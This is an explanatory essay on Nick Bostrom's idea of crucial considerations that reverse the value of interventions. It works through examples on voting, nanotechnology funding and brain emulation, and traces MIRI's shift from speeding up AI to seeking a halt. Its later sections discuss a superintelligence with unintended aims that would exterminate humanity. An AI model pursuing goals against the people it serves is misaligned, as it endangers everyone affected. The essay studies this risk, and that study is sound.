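# Crucial considerations that reverse the value of AI interventions

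## What a crucial consideration is and where the idea came from

A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than only adjust it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and it has spread among people who try to influence the long-term future, including the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It matters to them because a plan for making AI go well usually rests on several guesses about how companies, governments and machines will behave, and one wrong guess can make a helpful plan harmful.

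*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk Bostrom gave in Oxford on 9 July 2014, introduces the idea with the example of a hiker crossing a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. He keeps correcting his bearing and tries to work out how much water he can pour away without running out before he arrives. Then he notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle may have turned by any amount, so he can't use it to find north, and all the corrections he based on it are worthless.

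The hiker has lost his reason for thinking he is walking the right way, but he has not learned that he is walking the wrong way. In some respects this is worse than finding that the maker painted the wrong end of the needle red, because then he could simply turn round. Both discoveries are crucial considerations, but only the second would show him that his plan was taking him away from his goal.

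### The definitions

Bostrom informally defined a crucial consideration in two ways, as a consideration that would overturn our conclusions about how to direct our efforts, and as one that might reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority. He also gave a narrower definition for people who already have a fixed standard for judging outcomes. For them, a crucial consideration "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal".

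The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If new evidence raises the chance of harm to 40%, the expected value becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Better information about the probabilities is enough to make the expected value negative, even though the possible outcomes are the same.

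A subgoal is an aim that someone pursues because it serves a final aim. Hardly anyone wants slower progress in computer chips for its own sake, but someone who wants humanity to survive the arrival of very capable AI might want it as a means. A crucial consideration does damage when it overturns a subgoal, because people commit years of work to subgoals and seldom revisit the arguments for them.

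The narrower definition covers large changes of any kind. A rise in expected value from 10 to 1,000 is as radical as a fall from 10 to −10, and it might well change what a person should work on. The fall is more serious because it changes the sign, meaning whether an action or goal is good or bad on balance, regardless of how good or bad it is. Bostrom's working question for a goal is whether we want more or less of it. A sign reversal is a change in the assessed sign of the same action.

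It can be hard to tell whether even a small action does good or harm. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type in every address by hand. The list takes little effort to set up and makes everybody's work go a little faster. But the department's work may hasten AI, and if people need more time to prepare for AI than they will get, the mailing list may make the world slightly worse in expectation. The effect is minute, and few people would accept it as a reason not to set up the list. The example is useful because every step is plausible, yet the conclusion contradicts common sense.

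A crucial consideration component is an idea or piece of data that settles nothing on its own but has a good chance of becoming central to a crucial consideration once someone finds the missing piece. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about one subgoal that alternately count for and against it. Bostrom began with a ladder about whether to vote in a national election before turning to his main technical example, funding for nanotechnology.

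A citizen decides to vote, to help put the better candidate into office. Then he reflects that his vote is very unlikely to change the result and that he could put the time to better use. But the winner will affect millions of lives. Suppose the better candidate would bring 50 million people a benefit worth $10 each, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in five million. The expected benefit of voting is then $100, which is enough to justify a trip to the polling station. However, a single vote can decide only a close election, and in a close election about half the voters choose the worse candidate. So either the candidates are nearly equal in merit or a typical voter's judgment carries almost no information about which is better, and in both cases he may as well stay at home.

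The reasoning continues. He is a better judge than the typical voter, so he should vote; but most people believe that about themselves, so he should not. Having reasoned this far shows that he is exceptional, so he should vote; but if he is that exceptional, his time is too valuable to spend waiting to vote. Not voting would make him look disloyal to his friends and reduce his influence, but explaining his subtle reasons might make him look clever and increase it. Bostrom stopped at the tenth step only because he had run out of energy. The example shows that someone who has reached the sixth step has no obvious reason to think it is the last.

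### From a closing remark to a research aim

The phrase is older than the talk. Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, a chapter in an academic collection about nanotechnology, examined why it is so hard to judge a technological revolution ethically while it is still beginning. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, it is unclear how far human choices bring it about, and it may change the culture, and perhaps the human nature, of the people who are doing the judging. According to EA Forum's *Crucial consideration*, an entry in the wiki of the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the concept first appears on page 149 of the chapter, three pages before its end. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good.)

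In the 2007 passage, Bostrom warned that "perhaps around the corner lurks some crucial consideration that we have ignored", one that would convince us that our struggles so far had been "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction. Orthogonal effort moves us neither closer to the goal nor further from it, while effort that is worse than orthogonal moves us further from it. Bostrom was therefore already distinguishing wasted work from harmful work, though only briefly.

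Seven years later, the remark had developed into a small set of terms. The wiki entry cites *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people, for the terms "component" and "deliberation ladder". In the talk, he referred his audience to the book for fuller treatment of several examples. The talk was for a conference on effective altruism, and Pablo Stafforini, a writer in that movement, published a transcript. An older version of the EA Forum entry dated the arrival of "crucial consideration" in the movement to 2014 and did not mention the chapter. The two dates are compatible, because the concept was in print from 2007 and the movement took it up after the talk.

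The idea suited global priorities research, a field then taking shape that studies which problems, and which uses of money and time, would do the most good. One branch of it is macrostrategy, which the EA Forum wiki defines as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. The wiki describes Bostrom as a pioneer of macrostrategy and the field as a core focus of his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Researchers in this area have to choose what to investigate, and *The importance of crucial considerations*, a page on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, uses the value of information to explain why crucial considerations attract them: research is worth what it adds to later decisions, and a finding that redirects effort can add a great deal.

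Suppose a foundation thinks its programme has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, for an expected value of 80. It can pay for one of two studies. The first would increase the programme's effect by 5%, whether good or harmful, which raises the expected value to 84. The second would determine whether the programme does good or harm, so the foundation could cancel it if it is harmful. That raises the expected value to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The second study is therefore worth 10 units and the first 4, even though the foundation was already fairly confident that its programme did good. The comparison favours the second study because it assumes that research can settle the question, which is often impossible in long-range strategy.

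### Signposts

Bostrom used chess to explain why people rely on subgoals even though they can mislead badly. An ideal player would follow every line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines. A chess program therefore looks some number of moves ahead and then scores the position with a rough formula based on material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Economists who advise on public policy do something similar when they score a country by output, employment, equality and the state of the environment. People can measure these quantities, and experience has linked them to the final aim, though none of them is itself that aim.

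A wrong sign in such a formula is much more dangerous than a wrong weight. A program that gives king safety slightly too little weight will play slightly worse. But if it subtracts king safety where it should add it, it will choose moves that expose its own king, and the further ahead it searches, the worse it will play.

Bostrom proposed that someone who wants the best long-run future should, as a first rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could hold). That goal is still too remote to guide a decision about next year's budget, so he looked for intermediate quantities, which he called signposts. We should have strong reason to be sure whether increasing a signpost is good or bad, and we should be able to tell whether a given action increases or decreases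 it.

The demands conflict, so a useful signpost is a compromise between them. "Maximise expected value" is indisputably a good aim, but it doesn't help us judge any particular action. Progress on "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to measure, but nobody can be sure that a fuller room is better, and past some point it is surely worse.

Bostrom offered a list of candidates and stressed that it was tentative. His slides have "yes" next to international peace and cooperation, the growth of effective altruism, biological enhancement of human thinking, solutions to the problem of controlling AI, and a longer lead for whichever AI project is in front. They have "no" next to faster progress in computer hardware, AI and nanotechnology, and a hesitant "no" next to synthetic biology and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). Economic growth and the prevention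 of small and medium-sized catastrophes got only a question mark. Even preventing a modest disaster could do harm, because the disaster might have prompted people to build safeguards against a bigger one.

Anyone can track progress in computer hardware through the speed and price of chips, but deciding whether faster progress is good takes judgment. Bostrom guessed that slower progress would be better because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of what they were doing. Believing that some other technology was about to destroy humanity would overturn this guess, he added, since it might then be better to get AI quickly and hope that it helped.

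### Three ways a sign can reverse

Reversals happen through different mechanisms, and the right response depends on the mechanism. Let *b* be the good that a piece of work does by its intended route, *h* the harm it does as a side effect, and *d* the value of what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved. The net value of doing the work is *b* − *h* − *d*. The numbers that follow are invented.

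A newly discovered harm can outweigh a project's benefit. A project that does 10 units of good, displaces nothing, and seems to have no side effects appears to have a value of 10. If someone then notices a side effect that does 14 units of harm, the estimate falls to −4. The secretary's mailing list is an example. Because the benefit is real, a redesign could still make the project worthwhile. Cutting the harm to 6, for instance, would raise the value to 4.

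An action can have the opposite of its expected effect. For example, campaigners might publish warnings about a dangerous technology, believing that each campaign delays it by 10 months, and count each month of delay as one unit of good. But if the warnings attract investors and each campaign brings the technology forward by 10 months, the benefit *b* is −10 instead of 10. There are no side effects to redesign, and a more persuasive campaign does more harm. Stopping brings the value to zero, and the opposite course, if there is one, may now be better.

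The benefit can also shrink until the work is worth less than what it displaces. If work worth 10 displaces work worth 9, the net gain is 1. If closer study shows the work is worth only 8, there is a net loss of 1. After this one-fifth drop in the estimate, the work still does good, but the same people would do more good with the work it displaces. The sign also flips if the work keeps its value of 10 but the displaced work turns out to be worth 11. Bostrom insisted on asking how much good an action would do relative to the alternatives, not only whether it would do good.

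What an action displaces can change whether the action is good or bad, but not whether its goal is. When Bostrom asked whether we want more or less of some quantity, he imagined changing it without any effort or resources, so the change would displace nothing. Someone can therefore consistently believe that progress on controlling AI is good and that a particular grant for it is bad, because the grant draws a gifted researcher away from something better.

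The voting ladder contains all three mechanisms. Most of its arguments against voting lower the value of the vote, or raise the value of the citizen's time, until the trip is no longer worthwhile. The thought that his friends would find him disloyal introduces a new harm from staying at home. The reply that they would find him clever reverses the causal link between staying at home and their opinion of him.

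### What does not count as a reversal

A finding of no effect is not a sign reversal. If a programme that seemed to be worth 10 turns out to have no effect, those who ran it wasted their effort but didn't make the problem worse. The programme may still have caused a net loss by displacing other work, and if it kept people from work worth 9, that loss is 9. But this conclusion depends on a separate claim about what they would otherwise have done, which a study of the programme alone cannot establish. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove that there is none. An estimate of 1 with a margin of error of 4 either way is compatible with anything from a harm of 3 to a benefit of 5.

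A disagreement about values is not a reversal either. Suppose a farm policy brings people 10 units of benefit and animals 30 units of suffering. Someone who counts only people scores it at 10, and someone who counts both scores it at −20. They have the same facts, and neither has discovered anything. This is why Bostrom's narrower definition holds the standard of evaluation fixed and allows only the expected value of the subgoal to change. He acknowledged that this restriction has a drawback. He was speaking mostly within utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and he used the looser definitions for anyone who doubts utilitarianism itself.

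In practice the two kinds of dispute often occur together. The EA Forum entry describes an altruist who gives up animal products because of how factory farms treat animals. He later returns to them on the argument that demand for meat brings more animals into existence, then gives them up again because he concludes that those animals' lives contain more suffering than good. The argument for returning combines a causal claim, that demand for meat increases the number of farm animals, with a value claim, that an additional life benefits the world if it is a good one. Someone who rejects the value claim will not accept that argument, whatever the facts about farms may be.

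## Whether to fund nanotechnology: seven arguments that reverse each other

Bostrom's reasoning about crucial considerations first arose in connection with nanotechnology, and his 2014 talk presented a ladder of seven arguments about it. The ladder concerns atomically precise manufacturing, a technology nobody has built, which would let people program the construction of large objects with atomic precision. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also counts more ordinary research as nanotechnology, such as work on carbon nanotubes and folded DNA, but treats it separately.

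In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called the machines that would do this work assemblers. They would make almost anything, including more assemblers, from common materials. Parts of this sequence of arguments come from the book's twelfth chapter, which compares ways of stopping or steering the technology.

A new argument can refute an old one by showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. It can also outweigh the old argument by adding a more important consideration while leaving the old argument intact. An outweighed argument can prevail again if the new consideration turns out to be less important than it seemed, so it helps to ask at each step whether the previous argument was refuted or outweighed.

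### Benefits and weapons

The case for funding nanotechnology is that assemblers could transform medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. Physics and engineering research can determine whether they could. But anyone who supports funding for this reason alone is also assuming that people will use assemblers mainly as the funders intend.

The argument against funding nanotechnology is that armies and terrorists could use it too. Drexler thought that self-copying machines could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He also expected people to build dangerous replicators before they could build defences, because a replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Researchers can check part of this on paper, for example by working out what a replicator would need to survive outdoors, but they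 can't check how well the defences would hold until someone has built both the replicators and the defences. The danger outweighs the case for funding but doesn't refute it, because the medicines would be worth as much as before. If the weapons proved impractical, funding would look good again.

### "It will be built anyway"

Refusing to fund a dangerous technology helps only if it prevents the technology or usefully delays it. Bostrom's next argument is that refusal would do neither. If nanotechnology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it eventually. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do the work and the risk will be greater, so responsible people should fund it. This argument accepts the earlier claims about weapons but denies that they justify refusing to fund nanotechnology.

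Bostrom pointed out that the same template could apply to other technologies with large benefits and large dangers. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe if responsible developers get there first, *i* the probability if irresponsible developers do, and *q* the probability that someone else builds the technology if the responsible developers refrain. Refraining then carries a risk of *q* × *i*, and going ahead is safer only if *r* is smaller than *q* × *i*. With invented values of 10% for *r* and 30% for *i*, going ahead is safer whenever *q* is above one third. Refraining carries a risk of 27% if *q* is 90%, but only 6% if *q* is 20%, in which case the responsible developers should hold back.

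In this sum, if responsible developers would be just as dangerous as the others, *r* equals *i*, and refraining is never the riskier choice, even if somebody is certain to build the technology. The argument therefore depends on a real difference in conduct, and most developers believe that they are the responsible ones. Even if the technology will arrive sooner or later, the timing matters, because *i* may fall if restraint delays the technology by twenty years and people use those years well.

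The value of *q* depends on who is refraining. Bostrom said that "we" might be the people in the room, the people of Britain or the Western democracies. *q* is close to 1 for a single scientist, but it could be close to 0 for all capable governments acting together. Drexler argued that if individuals refrain, others will continue the work, and that a ban in one country or alliance would let a more repressive state take the lead. He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but still almost impossible. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with its own medical, military or economic benefit, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors also can't be sure of finding a microscopic replicator, which is easier to hide than a reactor.

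Those are factual claims, and people can check them for one technology at a time. The broader claim that somebody will always build it is harder to test, because believing it can make it true. Suppose five countries can each develop a weapon, and each does so because it expects the others to. All five predictions come true, but that doesn't show that the countries couldn't have agreed not to develop it.

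### Who leads, and when preparation begins

The fourth argument is that even if responsible developers should be first, they don't need more money, because the advanced democracies are already ahead. Extra funding would then only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. This is the easiest of the seven arguments to check, since anyone can compare laboratories and publications, though the comparison would miss secret programmes. Drexler made it in 1986 and judged that the democracies led in software and biotechnology. He wanted a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", and warned that with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal.

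Drexler's account of defence poses a problem for this argument. He believed that effective protection would require assemblers, so people could build it only after dangerous replicators had become possible. The most important period would then be the time between the leader's breakthrough and its rivals'. Suppose rivals will succeed in 25 years whatever happens, and the democracies in 20. Extra funding that brings the democracies' date forward to 15 years leaves them five fewer years to prepare before the breakthrough but extends their lead from five years to ten. The funding therefore helps if the work that matters must wait for assemblers.

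In his fifth step, Bostrom challenges a different assumption, that people will use the time before the breakthrough to prepare. Hardly anyone was doing so. On this view, serious preparation will begin only when a massive project is under way, because only then will people take the prospect seriously. A project that starts earlier also takes longer, because it starts with less knowledge. If a project launched today would take 25 years and one launched in 15 years would take 12, waiting delays the technology by two years but cuts the period of serious preparation from 25 years to 12. By this argument, the project should start immediately.

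If its premises are true, this refutes the argument for waiting, which was based on the wrong years. The premises are factual, and the history of other large projects provides evidence about them. But they support starting the project early, not speeding it up. In Bostrom's wording, we should push as hard as we can to get the project launched, and people who push hard for a launch may well fund faster work afterwards. If generous funding shortened the early project from 25 years to 10, there would be less time to prepare than if everyone had waited.

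Bostrom credited the point about preparation to Drexler's book, but it doesn't appear in chapter 12, where Drexler recommends selective delay until people are ready for the threats. Fifteen years later, in *Nanotechnology*, a letter to members of the Foresight Institute, which he chaired, Drexler (2001) did argue for speed, but because the world's general infrastructure improves over time, which allows a dangerous project to be smaller and easier to hide. The letter is also some evidence against the claim that nobody prepares in advance, since the institute had already written safety guidelines, mainly about accidents, without a massive project. Still, the preparation it describes is close to Bostrom's "virtually no serious effort". Drexler thought that methods to prevent deliberate abuse would take years or even decades to develop, and he was appealing for donations that one supporter would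 match up to a total of $35,000.

### Which technology should come first

Other inventions could also reduce the danger, though the reasoning so far has considered only preparation for nanotechnology. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or universal surveillance might prevent anyone from misusing assemblers. Both are dangerous, but Bostrom assumed that humanity would have to face those dangers anyway. He relied on what he calls the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible unless civilisation collapses. Our choice is then about which technology comes first. Superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little about the danger from superintelligence, so we should prefer to get superintelligence first and oppose extra funding for nanotechnology.

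Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the later risk from nanotechnology to 2%, the probability rises to 0.7 × 0.98 = 68.6%. This comparison assumes that superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. If governments learned enough from the arrival of nanotechnology to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the probability with nanotechnology first would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the preferred order would reverse.

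This step is the hardest to check because people will see which technology arrives first but never how the other order would have gone. More time to prepare would still be useful, but the order of arrival outweighs that benefit. Drexler would have accepted only part of the argument. He hoped that automated engineering, working far faster than human engineers, would help to design the defences. But he thought that the universal policing needed to stop independent development would, if run by anything like a modern government, be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent.

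### The scientists' goodwill

The last of the seven arguments is that a small group should not oppose the funding, because it has little influence over national budgets and could do more by befriending the researchers and persuading them to add safeguards. If it campaigned for cuts, nanotechnologists would dislike it and other scientists might regard it as anti-science. Drexler had made a similar point in chapter 12, that attempts at suppression would alienate concerned researchers and set potential allies against one another. Some of this can be checked by asking scientists how they regard their critics, and by looking at whether earlier campaigns changed budgets or only made enemies.

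The previous argument assumed that opposition has no downside beyond the effort it takes. Its reasoning about the order in which technologies should arrive still holds, but the damage to working relationships may outweigh it. This step therefore reverses the verdict on campaigning but not on the goal, so the seven arguments alternate less cleanly than they seem to. The question has also changed, from whether to fund nanotechnology, to whether to add funding, to whether to oppose it, and a person who does none of these things is acting in line with several of the answers.

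The voting ladder is an everyday parallel to the nanotechnology arguments, and it also has no obvious last step. The citizen changes the question too, from which candidate would govern better to what his friends will think of him.

### Brain emulation

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* applies the same kind of reasoning to whole brain emulation, an AI technology that would start from a detailed scan of a brain. Emulation looks like a relatively safe route to machine intelligence because people have long experience of human minds, and a faithful copy should keep the original person's motives. Engineers who build an AI from scratch have to give it suitable motives.

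An emulation that starts out human may not stay typical for long. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that once people can copy emulations cheaply, evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Each copy might still think much like a person, but the group could behave in ways that no human group does. This weakens the premise that familiarity with human beings makes emulations predictable.

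Bostrom's main worry was that research on brain emulation could first lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular brain. Scientists would learn how parts of the brain work before they could copy a whole one, and engineers could use those partial results to build AI. Such a system would lack a human being's motives, and its builders might understand it less well than a system of their own design. If it came first, money spent on the safer technology would have produced a more dangerous one, so even if emulations would be safe, it doesn't follow that funding them is. Some evidence on whether this would happen can come from how often findings about the brain end up in AI systems.

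Even if emulation succeeds, humanity would probably face a second transition, because emulations or their owners could go on to build more capable artificial minds. If going straight to advanced AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 70%. If emulation comes first, at a risk of 15%, and reduces the later risk from AI to 20%, the chance of getting through both transitions is 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which is slightly worse. Someone who put the direct risk at 60%, and thought that emulation would cut it to 40%, would prefer emulation, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 51% instead of 40%. Bostrom similarly concluded that the route through emulation is attractive only to those who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the direct one. No one can measure these probabilities in advance, which helps explain why he was hesitant when he answered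 "no" to faster progress on emulation in 2014.

PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* gives a more recent and different reason for doubt. It summarises an analysis based on the State of Brain Emulation 2025 report. According to the summary, emulation is decades away, scanning brains is slow and costly, and running the copies would take too much computing power to compete with purpose-built AI. It also describes the safety case as weak, with no clear advantage over AI for understanding human values. A language model wrote the summary, so it is weak evidence of what the analysis found. If the timing is right, though, emulation will come too late to make the arrival of advanced AI safer. That alone would make the funding useless for this purpose rather than harmful. But partial results could still feed into brain-inspired AI long before anyone copies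 a whole brain, so the funding could still carry its main danger without its main benefit.

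## The institute founded to speed up AI that came to oppose it

Some people had acted on the sixth argument about nanotechnology, that superintelligence should arrive before assemblers do, fourteen years before Bostrom's talk. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom the institute later described as internet entrepreneurs. They wanted to build a machine more intelligent than any person, and to do it soon. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building such a machine. Yudkowsky wrote down his reasons at nearly every stage, so his writings show which premises changed and roughly when.

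### Why faster AI looked good

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed the institute and explained why it needed to move quickly. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. He planned to get there by building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and that a superintelligence could prevent this, so he wanted the seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Those dates were his guess at the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not forecasts of when the seed AI would be built.

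The rest of the plan was also meant to get AI built quickly. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, and companies would pay to improve it because an AI that helped to debug programs would save them money. Supporters were to resist attempts to regulate AI and, if that failed, evade the rules, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. If nanotechnology arrived first anyway, some people might survive in space stations and build an AI later. After the institute opened, Yudkowsky added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete, but only because he now hoped that a small private team could build the AI with fewer resources.

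Some invented figures show why this plan was reasonable if its premises were true. Suppose nanotechnology has a 2% chance of destroying humanity each year until a superintelligence arrives and removes the danger. If the superintelligence arrives in 10 years, humanity's chance of survival is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If it arrives in 30 years, the chance is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. On these figures, slowing AI down increases the risk to everyone.

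### The belief that intelligence brings morality

The calculation assumes that the superintelligence will want to help. Yudkowsky recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. That post is part of a 2008 series about his early mistakes, in which *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument behind the belief.

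The argument began from the possibility that life has no meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so we can ignore this possibility when calculating expected value and act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is. Philosophers have failed to find out for 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, and we need a superintelligence to solve it. If someone objects that the superintelligence might exterminate us, then either extermination is right, or nothing is right and the objection has no force.

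The cancelling step is sound, because if building and not building are worth the same in a meaningless world, that world can't favour either. Yudkowsky's mistake was to assume that any mind that worked out what was right would feel compelled to do it. His calculation therefore left out a world in which some outcomes matter enormously and a machine knows this but pursues something else.

### Intelligence without good aims

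He came to see that possibility by asking what intelligence does. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) described generalising from three cases: human intelligence, natural selection, and a device in a story he was writing that forced a chosen outcome. Each narrows the future to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. Such a process doesn't need desires, since natural selection produces eyes and wings without having any.

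An artificial mind of this kind has a model, which predicts what each available action would lead to, and a utility function, which scores the results. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and the search for high-scoring actions, but it doesn't determine the scores. If the scores are wrong, as in the chess program that subtracts king safety, a better search makes the results worse. An advanced AI could learn in detail what people value, because that helps it predict them, yet give those values no weight in its own choices. Bostrom later used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

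Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own design from 1997 and concluded that the AI would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

The thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have terrible aims. To conclude that it probably would, one must also accept that few possible aims are good and that developers are unlikely to give it good ones without knowing how. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think there are moral truths that would move a fully rational mind, much as it would give up a preference that made no sense on reflection. They may be right, but a project that relied on this would risk everyone's life on an unsettled question about the nature of morality.

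Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't by itself reverse the value of speed. Using the earlier figures for nanotechnology, suppose a superintelligence has a 90% chance of good aims whenever it arrives. Arrival in 10 years then gives a good outcome with probability 0.82 × 0.9, or about 74%, and arrival in 30 years gives 49%. Speed is less valuable than before but still beneficial. If the chance of good aims instead depends on how long people have studied the problem, and is 10% after 10 years and 50% after 30, early arrival gives 8% and late arrival 27%, so speed does harm. Speed changes from beneficial to harmful only for someone who believes both that a machine's aims may be bad and that more time would make good aims much more likely.

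### The risk admitted, the plan unchanged

Yudkowsky accepted the first of those beliefs at least a year before he gave up on speeding up AI. According to his retrospective post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he was already working full-time in 2000 on how to give an AI a morality. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute stated that its mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). "Friendly" was his term for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them.

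In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called unfriendly AI an existential risk and cited a list by Bostrom that ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven sudden routes to extinction. He advised designers to assume that the first version had to be free of unrecoverable errors. But he wanted the technology quickly. In his policy headings, he put a minus sign beside regulation and beside relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up certain technologies altogether. He put a plus sign beside selective support for friendly AI.

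His reason was that the danger would grow with time. As computers became more powerful, building an AI would take less skill, but making it friendly would take just as much. With enough computing power, any good programmer could build one, and eventually somebody might do it by accident. The safest time to build one was therefore soon after it became feasible, when only the most able researchers could do it. He expected the work on friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful team could still win a race. He also still had some of his old faith in intelligence, and expected a well-designed AI to find and correct its programmers' moral errors as it matured.

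By 2001 he had noticed the overlooked consideration. It had changed the design of the AI, but not his view that building it sooner was better. He still thought the problem was fairly easy.

### When the plan changed

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his early proposals, saw what they would have done, and knew he "had to stop". Until then he had argued that a team that paused to work on safety would lose to teams that didn't care about it. Now he thought that beating the other teams was no protection, because even the best project could still not be good enough to avoid killing everyone. He changed his mind because he had a new argument about what an AI would do and a much lower opinion of his own understanding, not because of an experiment or a new machine.

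Yudkowsky's change of mind probably came between the spring of 2002 and the end of 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year, but he placed the insight after the draft of a paper that, according to Timelines, he announced in April 2002. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final change to 2003, the year the institute cancelled Flare, a programming language it had begun developing for AI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an old copy of the Wikipedia entry, says the institute turned to risk only in 2005, which is hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky published in 2001.

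The retrospective posts probably make the story neater than it was. Yudkowsky wrote them to teach lessons about reasoning, and they build up to a single moment of realization. They describe his attitude to friendliness in 2001 as a mere precaution, but he sounds considerably more worried in the document from that year. He said that he couldn't bear to reread his old writing and didn't trust his reconstruction of the 1997 argument. The stop was also less complete than it sounds. In April 2003 he still hoped to recruit "extremely bright programmers". In 2008, the year of the posts, the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, whose leader, Ben Goertzel, was the institute's director of research until 2010.

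Yudkowsky reckoned that he had missed the flaw for six years. He blamed his habit of finding a new justification for the same plan whenever someone refuted an old one. He also had a lot to lose by changing his mind. AI researchers and their audiences respected people who had written code or were at least ready to start, and an organisation founded to build an AI had no obvious role for someone who announced that he didn't know how. He accepted the argument even though it was a strange one about a machine nobody could build, and he lost status and momentum as a result. That is some evidence against the suspicion of motivated reasoning, but much weaker evidence that he ended up with the right answer, since he had confidently held two opposite views on speed and at least one of them was wrong.

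### From building safely to stopping everyone

For the next decade, the institute still planned to build an AI, or help build one, once it knew how to make it safe. In 2007 its mission was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI. In 2010 it changed this to developing the theory of safe AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology in other ways. That year *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the mission simply as lowering the risks from AI.

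In 2013 the institute took its present name and shifted its effort from public outreach to mathematical research on friendliness. Its new mission statement mentioned building an AI only "as necessary". Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky explaining that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so the institute should "just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map the unsolved theoretical problems and hold workshops on them. The institute changed its method but kept the view it had held since about 2002 on whether speeding up AI was good or bad.

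Yudkowsky also reversed his view of relinquishment, which he had marked as negative in 2001. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, the institute put policy and communication ahead of research and made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main aim. This change came more from evidence about the world than from any new argument. AI companies had advanced quickly, the institute judged that research on giving AI good aims had gone far too slowly to be ready in time, and the public reaction to the new chatbots suggested that governments might listen.

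Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't specify what aims it will end up with, and that a superintelligence with unintended aims would kill everyone in pursuing them. The "anyone" in the title includes responsible developers. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the race argument fails, because *r* and *i* in the earlier calculation about responsible and irresponsible developers are equal and both close to 1, so a responsible group gains nothing by getting there first.

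One practical objection from 2001 has also weakened. Yudkowsky predicted that rising computer power would bring AI within reach of "a lone hacker in a basement", whom no treaty could control. Companies now train the most capable systems on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are far easier for inspectors and intelligence agencies to find. His prediction could still come true if chips become cheaper and methods more efficient. Whether a halt would create an overhang is a separate dispute.

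### Replies to the case for a halt

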